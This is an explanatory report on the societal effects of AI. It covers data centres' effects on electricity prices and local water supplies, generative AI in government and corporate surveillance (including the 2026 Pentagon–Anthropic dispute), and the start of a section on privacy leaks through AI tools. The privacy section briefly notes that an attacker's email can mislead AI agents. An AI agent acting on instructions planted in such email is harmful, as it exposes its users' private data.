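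These accounts conflict less than they seem to. When supply is only just short, removing any one cause of the shortage can lower the price a lot. Fewer data centres, fewer power plant retirements or a different demand forecast would each have done this, which is why the shares of the price rise that analysts attribute to each cause can add up to more than 100%.

High capacity prices are meant to attract new power stations, but so far they have attracted very few. The latest auction secured about 525 MW from new and upgraded plants and fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's target. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes an almost identical shortfall the year before to both the surge in data centres and supply-chain problems. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors are wary because they don't know how many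 data centres will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

New transmission lines are a separate cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, found 130 local transmission projects connected with data centres in PJM's plans for 2024, at a cost of $4.36 billion. PJM's filings described only six of them as costing other customers nothing. Beer and colleagues point out that data centres may have paid for some of the others through contracts missing from those filings.

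Even in PJM, data centres do not account for most of the rise in wholesale costs. Those costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor's August report covers, and data-centre load made up 9% of the total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*). That 9% is about $5 billion, while the increase was about $18 billion.

### Wholesale prices elsewhere

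A study by Ryu and Hiatt at the University of Southern California traced the price effect from the grid to the household. Hiatt summarises it in *Rising Electricity Rates: Don't Blame the Data Centers*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that blames rising rates partly on wind and solar power. The brief does not name a funder for the study.

The study found that in California, the arrival of a data centre raised congestion costs, the surcharge for moving power through crowded lines, by $1.45 to $2.30 per MWh at its connection point. Across 55 price zones in four other markets, including PJM and Texas, the wholesale price rose by $3.44 per MWh over the year after each arrival, mostly because grid operators had to use more expensive power stations. If utilities passed on the full increase, an average home would pay about $37 more a year.

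Households saw much smaller increases. Doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62% rise in residential prices, or under a dollar a month. The effect appeared mainly at small cooperative and municipal utilities, and the study found no significant effect at the investor-owned companies that serve 68% of customers. Hiatt attributes the difference to large utilities being better protected against swings in the market price. The retail figures are correlations, and the data come from years when most grids still had adequate reserves. Hiatt expects that the effects could grow as reserves shrink.

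Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled how data centres could affect household electricity costs in Texas. They placed 371 current and planned data-centre projects, totalling 38.9 GW, on a map of the state's main grid for 2030. They then used a model to find the cheapest mix of new power stations, batteries and lines, and compared wholesale prices with and without the data centres. They used a second model to estimate which existing lines would need strengthening, and divided the cost among customers roughly as Texas does now.

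Residential electricity was 1.64 cents per kWh more expensive, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and charges for new power lines caused the other 32%. Requiring data centres to pay for their own lines would therefore address less than a third of the increase.

This is one of many cases they ran. It uses 2023 weather, and weather from other years gives 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres cuts the increase to 0.92 cents, but would expose people living nearby to the exhaust. The total includes about 8 GW of data centres that already run. If cancellations left only a quarter of the 38.9 GW, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 for the full amount, because the cost of building new plants sets the price once the grid needs any. The model covers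 only May to October, and Zhou and colleagues say their figures are not forecasts of actual bills. The US Department of Energy funded the researchers who work at a national laboratory. The others are at Oregon State University.

### How both kinds of study can be right

The EPRI study measures what happened on average across the country while the grid had spare capacity. Its data end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. Companies added 21.3 GW of data-centre capacity across the contiguous United States over the ten years the study covers. The Texas scenario has nearly twice as much in one state by 2030, equal to almost half the record peak demand on the state's main grid.

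Comparisons between states also miss costs that cross state borders. PJM's auction usually sets one price for most of its territory, so data centres in Virginia can raise the capacity price in Pennsylvania. Beer and colleagues cite a report for the utilities' trade association that found some of the Northeast's largest rate increases in Pennsylvania and Maryland, partly because of capacity prices. Customers of Virginia's main utility, Dominion, which owns its power stations, saw only a small effect. A researcher comparing those states could easily conclude that data centres keep prices down. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighbouring states, but the result is inconclusive because highway mileage barely predicts data centres in those states (F = 0.7).

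The Texas model, by contrast, includes the higher wholesale price and the cost of new lines, but it holds most other charges constant and leaves out what data centres would pay towards the cost of existing lines. The true increase could therefore be smaller than 1.64 cents.

Both effects also depend on the data centres being built and staying in operation. If utilities build for demand that never arrives, they must spread the fixed costs over fewer kWh than planned, and the saving that EPRI found becomes a loss. For this reason, several states now require large customers to sign long contracts or pay a minimum bill, but most of these arrangements date from 2025 or later, and no major customer has yet tested them by leaving.

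## How much water do data centres take, and from whom?

Answering an ordinary chatbot prompt evaporates a few drops of water at the data centre, and America's data centres took about 0.2% of the water that public utilities supplied in 2024. But one large site can need more water on the hottest day of the year than its town has to spare. Water utilities have to build enough capacity for that day, so the yearly totals that companies publish are a poor guide to the strain on a town's supply.

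### Cooling with water and without it

Air or a sealed loop of liquid carries heat away from the chips without using up water. Data centres then use most of their water to release that heat outdoors. In a cooling tower, some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. A dry cooler instead uses fans to blow outside air over pipes, like a car radiator. Many newer sites use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation only in hot weather.

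A dry cooler can't cool anything below the temperature of the outside air, but evaporation can cool down to the wet-bulb temperature, which falls as the air gets drier. On a 38°C day with 20% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 21°C. Ordinary air-cooled servers need cooling supplied at around 29°C, so on such a day a cooling tower is enough, while a dry cooler has to be supplemented with electric chillers. Liquid-cooled AI chips tolerate about 40°C and can go without evaporation on more days of the year, but at least a fifth of the load in an AI rack still relies on air cooling.

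Saving water therefore uses more electricity, mostly on summer days when the grid is stretched. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on company disclosures, that evaporative cooling can cut a data centre's peak electricity demand by 10–35%. For a site with 100 MW of computers, it estimates that evaporative cooling would free about 30 MW of power capacity and need 0.5–2.5 million US gallons (1.9–9.5 million litres) of water a day. The waterworks would cost roughly $12.5–62.5 million, compared with $37–71 million for 30 MW of new generators. These estimates are rough, but they help explain why companies keep asking for water. A town that insists on dry cooling protects its own water supply but adds to peak demand on the grid it shares with others.

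### Water taken and water lost

Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a source, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't come back. Data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of about 12% for all customers of American public water systems. Homes consume 5–15%, because most of their water goes down the drain to a treatment plant.

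Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures for 12 data-centre operators, which evaporated between 0.06 and 1.36 litres of water for each kWh their computers used. Among the five largest, one company took 72% of the water but used 35% of the computing electricity. Water use depends at least as much on how a company cools its buildings as on how much computing it does.

Generating electricity and making chips for data centres also takes water. Power stations usually consume more of it than the data centres themselves. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 consumed 700,000 litres on site and 5.4 million litres including electricity generation. Most power-station water comes from rivers and lakes and isn't drinkable, whereas data centres mostly buy treated drinking water from the local utility. The combined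 total is useful for assessing demand on a river basin, but not for judging whether a town will have enough drinking water.

### A prompt and a bottle of water

Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to Gemini in May 2025 consumed 0.26 millilitres of water, about five drops. They multiplied the electricity that reached the computers by 1.15 litres of water per kWh, the average for Google's data centres. The result includes cooling water on Google's own sites but leaves out the water used by power stations and chip factories and for training the model.

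The popular claim that each message uses a bottle of water goes back to a 2023 paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and two colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3 used a 500 ml bottle for every 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or 10 to 50 ml each, depending on when and where it ran. They assumed about 4 Wh of electricity per response and included water evaporated at power stations, which made up most of the total. In September 2024 The Washington Post, working with Ren, published a figure of 519 ml for a 100-word email written by GPT-4. People dropped these details as they repeated the claim. The University of Georgia's *How Data Centers Impact Surface and Ground Waters* gives 16 ounces, or 473 ml, for "one AI query", whatever the model or the length of the answer.

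The email figure is based on 0.14 kWh of electricity per email, more than 400 times the 0.3 Wh that later measurements support for an ordinary question. That is unlikely to be right, because at 0.14 kWh each, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day would use 128 TWh a year, most of the roughly 150 TWh that all the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

The estimate's water rate is reasonable, at 3.7 litres per kWh for the data centre and the power station combined. At that rate, Google's median prompt would take about 0.9 ml, and a 500 ml bottle would cover about 560 prompts.

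Ren has reasonably objected to how Google presented its figure. Elsworth and colleagues compared their 0.26 ml with earlier estimates of 45 to 50 ml, but one of these includes water used at power stations and another comes from a study of a model's whole life cycle. Including water used at power stations raises Google's figure three- or fourfold, which still leaves it at least ten times lower than the GPT-3 estimate. Better models and chips could account for much of the remaining gap, since Google reports that its energy use per prompt fell 33-fold in one year.

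Heavier uses take more water. An AI agent that uses about 40 Wh on a software task would take around 150 ml at the same 3.7 litres per kWh, so three or four tasks would use about as much as a 500 ml bottle holds.

### Why the hottest day matters most

A water utility sizes its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand, so its engineers look at each customer's peaking factor, which is the customer's highest daily demand divided by its average daily demand. Groups of ordinary customers usually have a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Data centres with cooling towers that run all year have a factor a little above 2. Those that evaporate water only in hot weather often reach 6 and sometimes exceed 10, because they use nearly all their water in a few weeks.

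A data centre designed to use less water over the year can still require a utility to build almost as much capacity. In Wisconsin, Microsoft planned a data centre that would average 23,000 gallons a day, about what 80 households use, but asked for 700,000 gallons a day of capacity for hot spells. The last national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, found that systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people had an average of 680,000 gallons a day to spare.

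Claims about "closed-loop" cooling can mislead for the same reason. Meta describes its site in Lebanon, Indiana, as a closed loop that will use no water for most of the year, but the loop is only the part inside the building. Meta has secured up to 8 million gallons of water a day, mainly for hot weather, and the utility doesn't expect to deliver all of it until 2031.

Han and colleagues forecast data centres' national water demand by applying the 12 operators' water use per kWh to growth rates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which they extended from 2028 to 2030. They multiplied average daily demand by a peaking factor of 4.5 to get the capacity that data centres would need. In their high-growth case, average demand reaches 402 million gallons a day in 2030, which requires about 1,809 million gallons of daily capacity. That is about 1,450 million more than the 357 million needed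 in 2024.

| American data centres in 2030 | If water use per kWh stays at its 2024 level | If it falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, gallons a year | 80–150 billion | 43–78 billion |
| Share of public supply withdrawn | 0.6–1.1% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Share of public supply consumed | 4–7% | 2–4% |
| New capacity needed since 2024, gallons a day | 697–1,451 million | 227–604 million |
| Value of that capacity | $7–58 billion | $2–24 billion |

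For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because the forecast adds up local reservations, and the sites won't all peak on the same day. Some of the capacity also already exists.

Another reason the top of each range looks too high is that the high-growth case implies American data centres would use roughly 930 TWh of electricity in 2030, about as much as the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use. The low-growth figures are more believable, but even they would require 227 to 697 million gallons a day of new water capacity.

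The peaking factor is less of a weakness. Estimates for northern Virginia's data centres as a group range from 3.5 to 3.7, and the researchers added a reserve of about 25% because utilities plan for worse days than any they have seen.

### Newton County, Georgia

Newton County, about 30 miles from Atlanta, has become the best-known American example of data centres straining a water supply. Tan reported in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* (New York Times, July 2025) that nine companies had recently applied to build data centres there, some asking for as much as 6 million gallons a day. Newton County's *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024) gives the treatment plants' capacity and local planners' forecast of demand. The spare capacity below is the plants' capacity minus that forecast.

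| Million gallons a day | 2025 | 2030, after a planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Most the plants may treat in a day | 29.5 | 39.5 |
| Expected demand on the highest day | 21.2–25.3 | 24.3–34.9 |
| Spare capacity on that day | 4.2–8.3 | 4.6–15.2 |

If one of the applicants needed its full 6 million gallons on the hottest day, and that was six times its average daily use, it would take 1 million gallons on an average day, or 5–6% of what the county's plants supply. On the hottest day in 2025, it would have taken nearly three-quarters of the spare capacity under the lowest demand forecast and more than all of it under the highest. The expansion, which the planners expected to cost $125 million, would leave room for two such sites in 2030 under the lowest forecast and none under the highest.

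Some of the reporting on Newton County overstates the data centres' share of its water use. Tan writes that 6 million gallons is more than the whole county uses in a day, but the planners put average demand at 17 to 21 million, including water sold to neighbouring counties. Tan's lower total probably covers only customers of the Newton County Water and Sewerage Authority. The authority's director told Tan that Meta's data centre takes about 10% of the county's water. Tan writes that a data centre like Meta's typically uses 500,000 gallons a day, which is 10% of 5 million but about 2.5% of 20 million.

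Data centres also aren't the main reason planners fear a shortage. The planners attribute much of the expected growth in demand to an electric-car factory for Rivian, which could need 4.1 million gallons a day, and to the drug company Takeda. The "deficit by 2030" that Tan mentions appears only in their higher forecasts. In the lowest, average demand doesn't pass the permitted limit until about 2045. The mayor of one town in the county told Tan that water rates would rise 33% in two years, compared with the usual 2% a year. Rivian, Takeda and new housing would cause some of that increase even if no more data centres came.

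Treated wastewater is a cheaper option for the county than new reservoirs. The county's water authority planned to start supplying it for cooling towers and other industrial uses by October 2026, according to Floyd in *Staying Ahead of the H20 Curve*.

### Brown water and missing water

The jar of brown water from Newton County that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez held up in Congress relates to a complaint about construction, not cooling. Beverly and Jeff Morris live about 1,000 feet from Meta's site and draw their water from a private well. They say sediment began clogging their pipes and appliances after construction started in 2018. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026) reports that they and three other families sued Meta in 2026, alleging that clearing, blasting and digging disturbed the groundwater.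 Meta denies this, citing a study it commissioned that found groundwater flows away from their homes, and says its water comes from the local utility.

Nobody tested the wells before construction, so the cause will be hard to prove. If the families are right, a warehouse built the same way could have done the same damage. Meta also planned this site years before the generative AI boom.

Better evidence that a data centre strained a public water system comes from Fayette County, on the other side of Atlanta. E&E News' *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* reports that residents of one subdivision noticed low water pressure. The utility investigated and found two industrial-scale connections to a data-centre campus, one installed without its knowledge and the other not linked to the developer's account. The developer, Quality Technology Services, had used more than 29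 million gallons without being billed, far above the peak it had agreed to, and the utility had no working way of enforcing that limit.

### Is the worry overblown?

Defenders of data centres start with the national totals. Public supply is only about 14.5% of the water that the United States withdraws for its main uses, so data centres' share of all withdrawals would be 0.1–0.2% in 2030. Crop irrigation takes 43%. Manganiello (2026), who works for a Georgia river-protection group and is not sympathetic to the industry, says one 80-acre irrigated field consumes 26 million gallons a year. That is three times what Microsoft's Wisconsin site would withdraw. Defenders also point to the water used by golf courses and in producing hamburgers. The industry cites a Virginia state study which found that most data centres use no more water than an average large office building, under 7 million gallons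 a year, according to WSB-TV.

These comparisons are a good answer to someone who feels guilty about sending a prompt, but not to a water utility concerned about public supply and peak demand. Most of a hamburger's water is rain that fell on the cattle's feed, and less than 2% of the total could have come from a public system. Golf courses get only 7–9% of their water from municipal drinking supplies, and their peaking factor (the ratio of peak to average demand) is usually below 3. The office-building comparison describes typical existing data centres, whereas the largest proposed ones could use 7 million gallons in a few days. The bottle claim, by contrast, overstates the use of drinking water because it includes river water used at power stations.

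A data centre's effect on a town's water supply depends on its size relative to the local system. Akinade and colleagues found that, across ten American sites, a single data centre's peak evaporation ranged from 0.2% to 134% of what the host utility can deliver in a day. Ren is an author of this study, of *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* and of the original bottle paper, so much of the academic case for concern comes from one group. But the group's figures for pipes and permits come largely from public records that others can check.

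"Local supply" can mean the water a city delivers or the water in its rivers. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, roughly a quarter of the city's water. The city sued a newspaper to keep such figures secret, and Google paid for the lawsuit. Yet Akinade and colleagues cite a study of river flows in droughts that rates the stress from a large data centre there as close to zero. The same study finds that a 250 MW site in Phoenix would take 43% of the river water available in a drought. New pipes and treatment plants could solve the problem in The Dalles, but they wouldn't increase the river water available in Phoenix.

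At least in Georgia, developers are adapting by asking for less water. State officials at Georgia Water Planning report that most proposals no longer request millions of gallons a day, as the officials had first feared they would. Requests around Atlanta reach 9 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling but are typically 5,000 to 50,000 for closed-loop systems. Johnson, in a similar presentation, describes a speculative project that cut its request from 9 million gallons a day to 0.39 million. The first figure residents hear may therefore be unreliable, as a developer's first request for electricity can be.

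Google planned a data centre near Montevideo, Uruguay, that would have used 7.6 million litres (about 2 million gallons) of drinking water a day. In 2023, during the country's worst drought in seven decades, the state water company was mixing salty estuary water into the capital's supply. Amid public opposition, Google switched the design to air cooling, which spared the drinking water but needs more electricity on hot days.

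## How is generative AI used for surveillance?

Generative AI makes surveillance cheaper mainly by helping people analyse the data. Governments and companies were already collecting phone locations, messages and social media posts in bulk, but they needed analysts to go through them. A language model can transcribe, translate, summarise and cross-reference these records in almost any quantity. There is little public evidence that the American government has used generative AI this way on its own population, and the best-known surveillance abuses involve older tools. The biggest dispute over AI surveillance, between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026, was about which future uses a contract should allow.

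### What language models add

Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing information about whole populations rather than named suspects. With older software, staff sort information into fields such as name and phone number, and the program looks for matching entries across databases. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used FALCON-SA, a tool from the data company Palantir, to link government and commercial records in this way. Interview transcripts and anonymous posts were much harder to use, because somebody had to read them first.

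Language models can process that kind of text directly, and can sometimes work out who wrote it from its style and content. In studies that Just Security cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and re-identified some participants in anonymized interviews. Other models inferred people's politics from text that didn't mention politics. An analyst can therefore ask for everyone in a dataset who probably has a certain trait, such as being likely to join a protest against ICE.

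Suppose an agency wants to go through 10 million social media posts of 50 words each. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. The posts come to about 670 million tokens, so a small model priced at 50 cents per million tokens would process them for about $330, plus the cost of its output.

These cheap answers can be wrong. One study of five language models found that they overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. Even a fairly accurate model can produce far more false alarms than correct matches when it searches for something rare. If 100 people in a population of a million are planning violence, a model that identifies all of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce about 10,000 false alarms. Analysts may act on those alarms anyway, since missing a real threat could be worse for them than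 pursuing a false one.

### Personal data for sale

Much of the data comes from data brokers, companies that compile information from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records and sell it. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil-liberties groups, describes many government purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought a product called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and trace where else one of them has been.

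Special Operations Command bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several military branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Civilian agencies buy phone location data too. According to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (Nazzaro, 2026), ICE also receives taxpayer, Medicaid and airline passenger data from other parts of the government.

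Agencies can buy and search this data without AI. But location records often come without names, and AI can connect a name to a phone much faster than an analyst. A phone that is at one address every night and another every weekday is fairly easy to link to a person once home and work records are in the same system.

### Which known uses involve generative AI?

Public debate tends to call all of these systems "AI". The table separates them.

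| Use | Who | Type of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging drivers with "suspicious" travel patterns | Customs and Border Protection | Older: licence-plate cameras and pattern analysis |
| Matching faces to photographs | Police forces | Older: face recognition |
| Linking government and commercial records | ICE | Older: record matching |
| Searching social media posts and scoring their tone | FBI, Department of Homeland Security | Older: keyword search and text scoring |
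| Looking for alleged terrorist sympathies in online posts | State Department | AI, type not public |
| Summarising and translating tips from the public | ICE | Generative |
| Analysing intelligence | Pentagon | Generative (Claude) |
| Planning systems to monitor social media | Accounts linked to China | Generative (ChatGPT) |

The clearest harm to individuals comes from face recognition. Police in the United States have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on false matches, according to the ACLU and CDT. Face recognition compares images and doesn't depend on language models, so those arrests are weak evidence of the dangers of ChatGPT or Claude.

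The generative uses known so far are more mundane. The Department of Homeland Security's list of its AI systems, published in January 2026, includes a Palantir tool that uses a language model to summarise and translate tips sent to ICE. Some police forces use Draft One, made by the equipment company Axon, to draft reports from body-camera audio. Both tools save staff time on information the agencies already had, although faster handling of tips could mean that ICE acts on more of them. Agencies don't have to list national security uses publicly, so the most intrusive systems may well be missing from this record.

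Some of the better evidence from abroad comes from AI companies' reports on the misuse of their products. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to help with code and sales material for a tool that monitored Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China. The tool appeared to run on Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning other accounts whose users had asked for help planning social media monitoring and a system to track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. These requests don't prove that anyone used the systems. But OpenAI can't see what people do with models they run themselves, so its reports may miss much of the activity.

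Employers monitor people too. In 2024 CNBC reported that Walmart, Delta and Starbucks were clients of Aware, whose software scans workplace messages for signs of discontent, bullying or harassment. Software that scores the tone of messages existed before ChatGPT, but a language model could also summarize a particular team's complaints for a manager.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the facts that neither side disputes. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce those terms and couldn't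 directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The talks broke down because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow analysis of purchased bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing, according to a New York Times report quoted by Scott, of the privacy group EPIC. Anthropic had already agreed that the National Security Agency (NSA) could use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to The Spokesman-Review, also citing the Times. Some of that material includes Americans' messages to people abroad, so Anthropic's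 limit was narrower than "no mass surveillance" might suggest.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for companies whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He said the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

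More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the agreement, which allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". OpenAI said the deal had stronger protections than Anthropic's, because its models would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would control the safety systems, and its staff would be involved.

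Many users were unconvinced, and some joined a boycott campaign called QuitGPT. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including deliberate tracking through purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

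The amendment's wording covers much of what the Pentagon had reportedly refused to give Anthropic. Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press points out that these words leave it unclear what happens to Americans' records that turn up in large datasets collected for another purpose. This is a serious gap because the government often describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental.

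OpenAI also says that its contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes wouldn't loosen its limits. Samir Jain of CDT told Fortune (2026) that nothing the company had released would stop the policies from changing. The published wording gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but not for the directives on surveillance, which makes Jain's reading more plausible. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept has since obtained through a lawsuit. They include one contract for OpenAI's classified work.

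### Two courts, opposite rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic's criticism in the press made the company untrustworthy. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied the company a fair process. She struck down the designation made under one of the two laws and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

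The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case about the second law, refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that overly restricted models might shut down during military operations, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

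For now, the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic out of contracts covered by the second law. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In May it had announced deals with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The two lawsuits concern how the government treated Anthropic, so neither will decide whether the government may use AI to analyse data it buys about Americans.

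### Does the law already set the limits?

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, said it was "crazy" to suggest that the Pentagon wanted to spy on Americans, and that the Pentagon was not the FBI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic had more to do with personalities and politics than with policy.

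Supporters also argue that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says the Pentagon needs certainty from a company whose product it depends on. That concern is reasonable for a product used in combat, but less so for a contract clause that Anthropic couldn't enforce remotely.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. Intelligence agencies argue that they can still buy location data without a warrant because the broker sells it willingly, and that the ruling may not cover their work anyway. The Pentagon's manual defines "publicly available" information to include anything the public can buy.

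Critics reply that the result for the person tracked is much the same. The 1986 Stored Communications Act restricts what phone and internet companies can give the government, but not what data brokers can. The Pentagon says FISA doesn't cover its purchases either. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter*'s reasoning to location records covering short periods. An agency may therefore need a warrant to demand records of someone's movements over one afternoon from a technology company, while claiming the right to buy years of similar data from a broker.

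The ACLU and CDT add that "lawful" offers little protection when the government interprets the law in secret. For nearly a decade, the NSA collected records of almost every phone call in the United States under a law that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. The public learned of this interpretation only in 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. Internal rules are also weak. A 2024 policy lets each intelligence agency decide which purchased datasets are sensitive. In June 2026, the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era rules on AI in national security with a general instruction to respect privacy and the law.

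Both sides can be right about the law because they mean different things by surveillance. American surveillance law doesn't define "mass surveillance", according to Lawfare. Tapping Americans' calls in bulk without warrants is plainly illegal, but filming everyone who comes to the Pentagon's door is not. If buying and analysing data doesn't count as surveillance, the Pentagon can promise not to conduct mass surveillance and still build profiles of millions of people.

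The critics have the stronger argument on purchased data, since no federal statute clearly prohibits the practice and the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it. Their argument about the Pentagon's intentions is weaker, because the request for bulk data is known mainly from press reports. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Nazzaro it seemed unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance.

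Amodei and his critics agree that Congress should settle the matter. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to get a warrant before buying certain kinds of sensitive data, but the Senate never took it up. EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, says Americans' privacy shouldn't depend on contract talks between a company and the military (EFF, 2026).

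### What people think of AI surveillance

Not all Americans oppose AI surveillance, and their opinions depend on who is doing it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2022, 46% of adults thought widespread police use of face recognition would be good for society, and 27% thought it would be bad. About two in three expected that police would use it to track everyone's location at all times. Many people apparently thought catching criminals justified constant tracking, or didn't think the tracking would affect them.

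They were more hostile to monitoring at work. In a Pew survey from December 2022, 61% opposed employers using AI to track workers' movements, and 81% thought AI monitoring would make workers feel inappropriately watched. Both surveys are too old to reflect experience with chatbots, and neither covered governments using language models to search purchased data. Surveillance has since become one of the complaints at data-centre protests, but protesters may be objecting to licence-plate cameras rather than to generative AI such as Claude.

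## How does private information leak through AI tools?

Most private information that leaks through AI tools leaks the same way it does from any online service. Companies keep copies, software fails, employees upload files they shouldn't, and courts or buyers obtain the records. One risk is specific to generative AI, that a model will recite personal details from its training data, but it looks like one of the smaller ones. AI agents that an attacker can mislead with an email are a newer risk and probably a larger one. In nearly every documented leak, no one has shown that the exposed information was then used against people. Such misuse is hard to trace, though, because a person who falls for a well-informed scam can rarely tell where the scammer's information came from.

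### Chats that companies keep

Chatbot providers usually store conversations so that users can return to them. Staff or contractors may read some conversations to check for abuse or grade the answers, and the company may use the chats to train later models. In 2025 Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default.

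People share sensitive information with AI chatbots. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, cite earlier research in which users had shared medical records, personal traumas and payslips. Contract workers who graded conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider in 2025 that they often saw real names, phone numbers and selfies, so strangers had access to those users' private information even if they did nothing with it.

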